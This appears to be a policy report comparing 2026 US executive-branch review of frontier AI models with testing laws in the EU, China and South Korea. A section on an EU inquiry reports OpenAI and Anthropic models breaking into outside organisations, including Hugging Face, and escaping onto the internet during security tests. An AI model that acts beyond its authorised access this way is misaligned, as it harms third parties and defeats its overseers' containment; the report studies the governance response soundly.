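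Some powers fall between voluntary review and licensing. American carmakers certify their own cars without prior approval, but regulators can order them to recall dangerous ones. A recall power gives companies a good reason to cooperate with a review without making it compulsory. In 2026 the US government showed that it had something like a recall power over AI models, which led critics to argue that its voluntary review was really a licence.

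### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Under section 3 of the text published in the Federal Register, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". Agencies use it to set a threshold, and a model that exceeds the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model does so, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right under the order to learn how its model scored.

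Through the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- help the government choose those partners, whose early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

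The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when it is released to the public. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long the public must then wait, so a public launch in December would be consistent with the text. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

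A licensing system would need a standard for approval, someone to grant or refuse it, and usually a way to appeal. Section 3 has none of these. It also provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The no-licence clause only prevents officials from claiming a licensing power under section 3. It doesn't affect their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer couldn't sue on the basis of the no-licence clause alone.

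### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers and sent Anthropic the export control directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days before the directive, so the directive worked more like a recall than a refusal to license a new product.

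Export law can apply to users inside the United States because it also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut them down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic suggested that the directive was a "misunderstanding" over security flaws in Fable 5. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute.

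The two sides negotiated for two weeks. According to Stratfor, Anthropic said on 26 June that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of government-approved organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in its headline.

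Anthropic had to make promises to get the controls lifted. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed an export licence after it agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

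OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave around 20 companies access to a preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a message to staff, telling them that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In public, Altman called the change "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

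Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

A limited release helps the chosen partners, who can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get it, but everyone else has to wait. In the June order, Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A preview for 20 companies is unlikely to reach many of these organizations directly, although they would benefit if the partners fixed flaws in software they use.

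### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not publish the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would begin using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about White House briefings for industry. Based on their accounts, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that:

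- the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks;
- during the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it;
- officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge;
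- officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the public version.

The storage rules address a real danger, because an unreleased model with strong hacking skills is worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Logs would help investigators trace a leak and might also discourage one.

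Testing a nearly finished model makes it more likely that the results apply to the version people will use. UK AISI had trouble ensuring this when OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had broken them. But a late test leaves little time for repairs. If testers found a serious flaw on day 25, the developer would have five days to fix it and the testers would have no time to check the fix, unless the developer delayed the release.

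Axios' sources also said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A national security risk could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber benchmark would not detect. If officials interpret the phrase that broadly, they might ask to review models that the order does not cover.

### What the secrecy protects

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the framework as the rules by which the federal government "now governs" the release of these models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon sent 132 pages of records, but officials had blacked out almost everything except a few names.

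Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government did have to supply an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes.

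| Withheld records | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework (7 pages) | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges such as those for internal deliberation and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority (7 pages) | 24 May | The same privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance (46 pages) | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

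No further disclosure appears to have followed by early December.

The earliest message about trusted partners in the index dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. They were still doing so in mid-September. The government also said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. This suggests that companies proposed customers and officials decided which ones could have the model early, much as Altman had told OpenAI's staff.

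Some of this information should stay secret, starting with the benchmark's tasks. If the threshold were published, attackers would learn which skills the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. Thieves could also use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose their targets.

These reasons for secrecy are much less convincing for the framework's procedures. An examination board keeps its questions secret but can still publish the syllabus, marking rules and appeals process. The government could similarly explain who makes each decision, how long each step takes, what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner, and how a developer can contest a decision. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American benchmark with the European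 Union's public criteria for classifying AI.

The government says that disclosing the seven-page framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it cannot separate out any part for release. That is hard to accept for every page, since officials had already discussed the framework's contents with selected companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim in the documents it reviewed.

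Without access to the procedures, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike, whether they choose partners on merit, or whether a developer fixed what the testers found. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Congress were also pressing the White House for answers.

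The secrecy may also affect competition. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up preparing its first frontier model would therefore have to guess at rules that officials have already explained to its largest competitors.

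### What the exclusion of open models leaves untested

The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials added that distinction in the framework. According to Axios, the framework also rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

There are practical reasons for the exclusion. A staged release to trusted partners makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download. Many developers of open models are small and could find secure storage and access logs expensive. The administration may also not want to slow American open models when Chinese developers release strong ones every few months, although it has not given this as its reason.

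But early testing matters most for open models, which the framework leaves out. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a mistake in an open model may be permanent. Mistakes are easier to correct in the models the framework covers.

Open models trail the best closed ones, which reduces the immediate danger, but the gap is only months, so an open model could reach today's threshold within a year without any review under the framework. Developers can offer open models to the government's testing centre at NIST before release, under its separate testing agreements. The centre can also assess them after release, when it can still warn defenders but it is too late to prevent the release.

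The exclusion could also give a developer a reason to publish a model's weights, because that would take the model outside the review. Most leading companies earn too much from closed models to do this just to save 30 days. The exclusion might matter more to a company that was undecided about publishing, especially if it expected a long wait before officials cleared a public launch.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

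Adam Conner made a detailed case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center is a liberal think tank, but the view is not confined to the left. An essay from a right-leaning group, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), likewise called the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Conner accepts that no single step created such a regime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

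1. A government runs a licensing system if it decides what standards models must meet, who may use them early and when companies may release them.
2. The Trump administration has begun to make all three decisions.
3. With the export order against Anthropic, it showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model.
4. Other developers know this, so they cannot safely refuse a request.
5. The review is therefore a licence in practice, whatever the government calls it.

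There is strong evidence that officials decided who could use some models early, since the government's own index refers to partners "cleared" for access. There is also good evidence on release timing, because OpenAI postponed a public launch and waited for approval. Conner's claim about standards is weaker, because the classified threshold determines which models the government reviews, and nothing public shows that a model must meet a certain standard before the government allows its release.

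It is also unclear how much fear of an export order influenced OpenAI. The request came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI plainly disliked the request, but it could have agreed reluctantly without believing that it had no choice. It also sells to the government, wanted help in reaching a wider release, and may have shared some of the security concerns.

The order's no-licence clause doesn't refute Conner's argument, though it is the simplest objection to it. He is describing how officials behave, and they could run a licensing system in practice while denying that they had created one. But he goes too far legally in calling the administration's later actions "a stark contradiction" of the clause, because the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export law, not section 3.

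Another objection is that no statute authorises the government to license AI models. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) treats this as a reason to distrust the process, but the lack of a statute also supports the claim that the review is voluntary, since a developer that declined it would break no law. If officials tried to impose a general licence, the developer would have a good case against it, because American courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance.

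Even a strong legal case may not help much in time, because leading developers replace their models every few months and a lawsuit can easily last longer than that. Export decisions are even harder to challenge, because the main export control statute exempts them from much of the court review that applies to ordinary regulation.

The government used an export power to obtain the kind of commitments that a licensing authority would demand. One objection to this comparison is that export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, whereas a product licence determines whether something is safe enough to sell at home. The June directive appears to fit the purpose of export controls, since it applied only to foreign nationals. The terms on which Lutnick lifted it fit less well, because Anthropic's promises about detecting risks and agreeing protocols for future releases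 concern how it runs its models for everyone, including Americans.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of June and July 2026, when both companies waited for officials to approve wider access. It is less clearly true of the framework since August, because outsiders don't know its terms or whether any developer has declined to take part. The Anthropic case doesn't show what would happen to a developer that declined, because by Anthropic's account the dispute was over security flaws, not a refusal to submit its models for testing.

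The government's power also depends partly on a technical weakness, since an export order can take a model away from Americans only if the developer cannot tell who is American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with reliable checks could keep its American customers during a future order. It would still lose its foreign customers and its foreign staff's work on the model, so the threat would remain serious.

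### Should the review be compulsory?

In the June order, the administration presents the review as a way to gain security without "overly burdensome regulation". It says that advanced AI raises new national security concerns and that agencies should address them by working "collaboratively" with companies. This approach has some advantages. Developers know their models better than officials do, and they are more likely to share early versions and awkward findings with a partner than with a regulator that could punish them. An agency can also change a voluntary process quickly as models improve.

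The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identified three ways the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Making the review mandatory would solve only the first problem. A mandatory 30-day cyber test would still miss a biological danger, and it could still end before the testers had finished.

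A law would also have to specify what officials can do with the results. Conner wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic asked for something similar when it called for a statutory process. Such a law would give the government more formal power than it has under the order, but a developer would know the grounds for a restriction and how to challenge it. Members of Congress have introduced similar bills.

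Other critics object to the voluntary arrangement itself. An essay in Just Security argues that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and that the order empowers both industry and the White House. A large developer might gain official approval for its model, influence over the rules and a head start for its best customers. The White House gains a say over releases without having to persuade Congress, publish a rule for comment or defend a written decision in court. Neither side has much reason to disclose the terms of the arrangement if both are content with them.

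OpenAI's public objections show that the companies are not always content, but the concern about accountability doesn't depend on whether they are. Officials may have had good reasons for holding back GPT-5.6 and for controlling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the public has no official findings by which to judge these decisions. Congress could require a short public notice after each review, stating how long it took, whether officials asked for changes or a delay, and on what legal authority. This information would not reveal test questions or customers' names.

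## Legal testing duties in the European Union, China and South Korea

The European Union, China and South Korea have written testing duties into published law, so developers there can at least read the rules. The laws use three designs:

- **A duty to test.** The developer examines its own model and keeps evidence for the authorities.
- **A power to test.** Officials may demand access to the model and examine it themselves.
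- **A filing system.** The developer submits its test results and has to wait until an authority accepts them before offering the service.

The EU requires testing by developers and also gives regulators the power to test models themselves. China relies on filing. South Korea requires testing for so few models that the requirement may not yet apply to any.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and can spread at scale.

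The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers can estimate this figure for an ordinary language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes used in the International Network's first joint test, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

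6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is almost four times the threshold, for a model released in 2024. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

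A developer can calculate this number before training begins, which it cannot do with the classified American threshold for hacking ability. But computing power is only a rough sign of danger, because a small model trained on the outputs of a stronger one may be good at hacking and still fall well below the computing threshold.

The EU's systemic-risk duties also apply to powerful open-weight models, which the American voluntary framework leaves out.

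### What the developer must do

*Article 55* of the Act gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay;
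- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, which explains the purpose of these duties, developers should evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market. They may use their own staff or independent outsiders. A developer that has met its duties can release the model without waiting for an official to approve the results.

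The EU AI Act refers to "standardised protocols", but Europe has no harmonised standard for testing frontier models. Developers mostly rely on a code of practice instead.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that follows it goes through roughly these steps:

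1. **Write a safety framework.** The developer sets out how it will assess risks and defines levels of risk, mostly in terms of what the model can do. It must finish this at least two weeks before release.
2. **Identify the risks.** Every developer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others specific to its model.
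3. **Analyse each risk.** The developer evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its likelihood and severity. Testers must make a serious effort at elicitation.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with its risk levels and leaves a margin for error. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.
5. **Add protections.** These include safeguards against misuse and security against theft of the weights.
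6. **Report to the AI Office.** The developer sends a "Model Report" with its evidence and reasoning by the day of release. In some cases it may send a shorter interim report and complete it within 15 business days.
7. **Keep watching.** The developer monitors the model after release, updates its assessment and reports serious incidents.

The code sets deadlines for a developer's first report of an incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

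The code also helps outside testers, who have struggled with having too little time to evaluate models. It gives 20 business days as a guide to how much time is enough for most evaluations, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Developers must also normally involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

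A weakness of the code is that developers set their own risk thresholds. A company that sets a high threshold for cyber risk can run excellent tests, stay below it and release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back. The AI Office can object, but it may not see the evidence until the day the model is released to the public.

More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list.

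Companies that decline to sign must still meet the duties in the Act. Meta, for example, has to evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offers in Europe and show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more simply, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In the spring of 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that requests for information and model access would become mandatory that August, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

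Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate and restrict AI models under the AI Act. It can start with an informal dialogue with the developer, then demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also investigate systemic risks directly, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

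EU officials can demand much more access than most voluntary testers get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, says they may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of their tests. This is useful because a developer that recorded the questions could train its next model to answer them.

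In urgent cases, the Commission can order a model withdrawn from the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. Anthropic wanted this sort of written power from the US government when it objected to the June export order.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies above €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could in theory be fined more than its annual turnover. But fines must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

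The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the relevant rules;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

Developers also have rights in the process. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

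The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. The headline of Pisonero Hernández's report put the number working on AI safety at 40 of its 140 staff. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In another press release, the European Commission (2026) said it would fund a dedicated European evaluation capacity, covering cybersecurity, which it expects to be ready in 2027. Until then, officials may sometimes lack the specialists to inspect a model, even when they have the legal right to do so.

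The Commission could also have difficulty finding outside experts. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, and many of the most experienced evaluators learned the work alongside the developers.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission soon faced a difficult case when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during security tests in summer 2026. Hugging Face was one of the organisations that OpenAI's models broke into.

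Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

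On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far.

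Before the Commission can fine anyone for the incidents themselves, it has to show that the Act applies to those incidents. According to Bloomberg's sources, they could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Other lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

One argument is that the tests are exempt. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, and the wording has no exception for tests that go wrong. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The reason, given in Recital 25, is that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

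On this view, a company that harms an outsider during a test is still legally responsible, but under other laws. Article 2(8) requires research to comply with applicable EU law, including data protection law. Member states also have criminal laws against hacking, though prosecutors may struggle to apply them when nobody intended the attack.

Several provisions suggest that the Act applies before a model is released. Developers must assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Under Recital 114, they should evaluate a model before it first goes on the market. These provisions would have very little effect if Article 2(8) removed every legal duty before release. The Code of Practice likewise refers to risk assessment along the "entire model lifecycle".

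*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of provisions. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, wrote the analysis before the incidents and focused mainly on models that companies use internally. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo argues that the Act plausibly covers a model once its developer starts using it inside the company, unless the company built and uses it solely for scientific research. Research and testing before that point would stay exempt. He also notes that developers of covered models have duties before public release.

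This would help the Commission if the companies were already using the models for ordinary work when the incidents happened. But "putting into service" a system for the company's own use means use *in the Union*, and both companies are based in California. Pistillo also considers whether the Act could apply because people in the EU use a system's output, but that would be a strained way to describe an attack on a European server.

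The exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion seems a poor fit for a model that escapes onto the internet, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, and its detailed rules for these trials are written for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Anthropic's testers thought they were running a simulation, so it would be odd to treat their mistake as a planned field trial.

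The wording of Article 2(8) favours the companies if the complaint is only that a test of an unreleased model caused harm. The Commission would have a stronger case against a developer that saw its model break into another company during a test, then released that model in Europe with a report that barely considered the risk. The release would bring the model under the Act, and the developer's failure to assess what it had seen would no longer be only a research matter. If the tested model was already on the European market, the exemption for activity before release would not apply.

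Another difficulty is that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission's power to fine took effect. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had that power. This problem does not arise with answers to the October requests, and the Commission could fine either company solely for giving misleading information in them.

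A complete exemption for testing would leave a large gap, because tests with safeguards switched off can be the most dangerous stage of a model's lifecycle. But testers look for dangerous behaviour so that developers can fix it, and some companies might look less hard if every bad result exposed them to a fine. The Commission could reduce this risk by penalising companies for careless containment and poor reporting, but not for merely discovering a dangerous ability.

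### China's filing system

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service that produces content for the public. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The authorities apply this requirement broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots. The measures do not apply to companies that only do research or that use a model internally.

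A provider first assesses its own service, then sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with materials such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can question the provider and test the service themselves before the national regulator completes the filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing process. Services that only build on a model already filed can often use a simpler local registration.

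A provider cannot lawfully launch a covered service until officials have accepted its filing, so in practice the filing system is much closer to licensing than the EU system is. Authorities can warn a provider that ignores the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data, add fines.

The technical requirements come from a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but the filing system gives it force, because a provider that fails to meet it has little reason to expect officials to accept its application. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described an earlier draft as a supporting document that made the Interim Measures more specific and practical.

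Companies helped write the rules they now follow. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax among its drafting organisations, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### Question banks and pass marks

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

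| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harm to the national image |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
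| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless medical or financial information |

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out such content. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each type in the first two groups and at least 20 for each other type, and the provider must update it at least once a month. People check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software such as keyword filters or classifiers checks the answers to a random sample of the same size.

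At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks before any outside filter is applied. Testing unfiltered answers is sensible because a filter can hide a model's unsafe answers, and people who download an open model can leave the filter out.

Two more question banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other has at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

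The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model has to answer most of these questions, so its provider cannot have it refuse to discuss politics and must keep its answers within official limits. This may partly explain why CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than American models did.

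Providers must also check training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a source contains illegal or "unhealthy" content, they may not use that source. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the checked items must be acceptable.

These rules are much more precise than anything in the EU's code. Providers know what score they need, and officials can repeat the test. But a single pass mark for 31 risks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions are about terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 25 and safe answers to everything else would score 97.5% and pass this part comfortably. It might then fail the refusal test, but that test also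 has an overall pass mark.

The provider also writes its own test questions. The standard sets their number and topics but not their difficulty, so a provider could meet it using only direct requests and miss the kind of weakness that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 using disguised requests.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

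### What the Chinese test leaves out

The standard measures whether a model produces forbidden content, not whether it can take over a network, guide a beginner through making a virus, or evade human control. A question about building a weapon could appear under headings such as terrorism or national security, and providers must look for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs. But no pass mark in the standard corresponds to UK AISI's cyber ranges or an uplift study. A provider could meet every requirement without learning how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the model.

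Version 2.0 of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses the risks of loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and sets no compulsory test. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks, but they do not set a test for frontier models either. The filing system would be an obvious place to add one, because officials already see services offered to the public before launch.

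### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It promotes the AI industry, requires labels on AI-generated content and regulates "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. One short article sets out its safety duties for the most powerful systems.

A developer covered by that article must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry does not have to approve the system before release. The act gives much less detail than the EU's code on how to test, and sets no pass marks like China's.

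South Korea's threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 2.6 times as much training computation to reach it. Under the implementing decree, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, officials reportedly said that no existing model met all three conditions.

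The combined test avoids burdening companies whose large models are harmless, but it is partly circular because officials need to know that a system is dangerous before they can require its developer to find out how dangerous it is. In the EU, developers must investigate a model's dangers once it reaches a certain size.

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for any company able to train such a model. The more serious threat is the ministry's power to order a developer that neglects its safety duties to stop or correct the violation. The ministry must issue this order first, and can fine the developer only if it disobeys.

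The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none were due before late January 2027. During this grace period, it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. The delay gives companies time to learn the rules and lets the government see whether its threshold covers the right models.

### The three laws compared

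| | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code; the AI Office may also test | The service provider; officials may also test | The developer |
| When | Before release and throughout the model's life | Before public launch, and again after important updates | Throughout the system's life |
| Which models or services | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Systems of at least 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions |
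| Against what | The developer's own risk levels, for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | 31 types of harmful content, with fixed pass marks | General duties to find and reduce risks |
| Must the state agree before release? | No, but it can order a model off the market | Yes, by accepting the filing | No |
| Main penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Correction orders and suspension, plus fines under other laws | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order, after the grace period |

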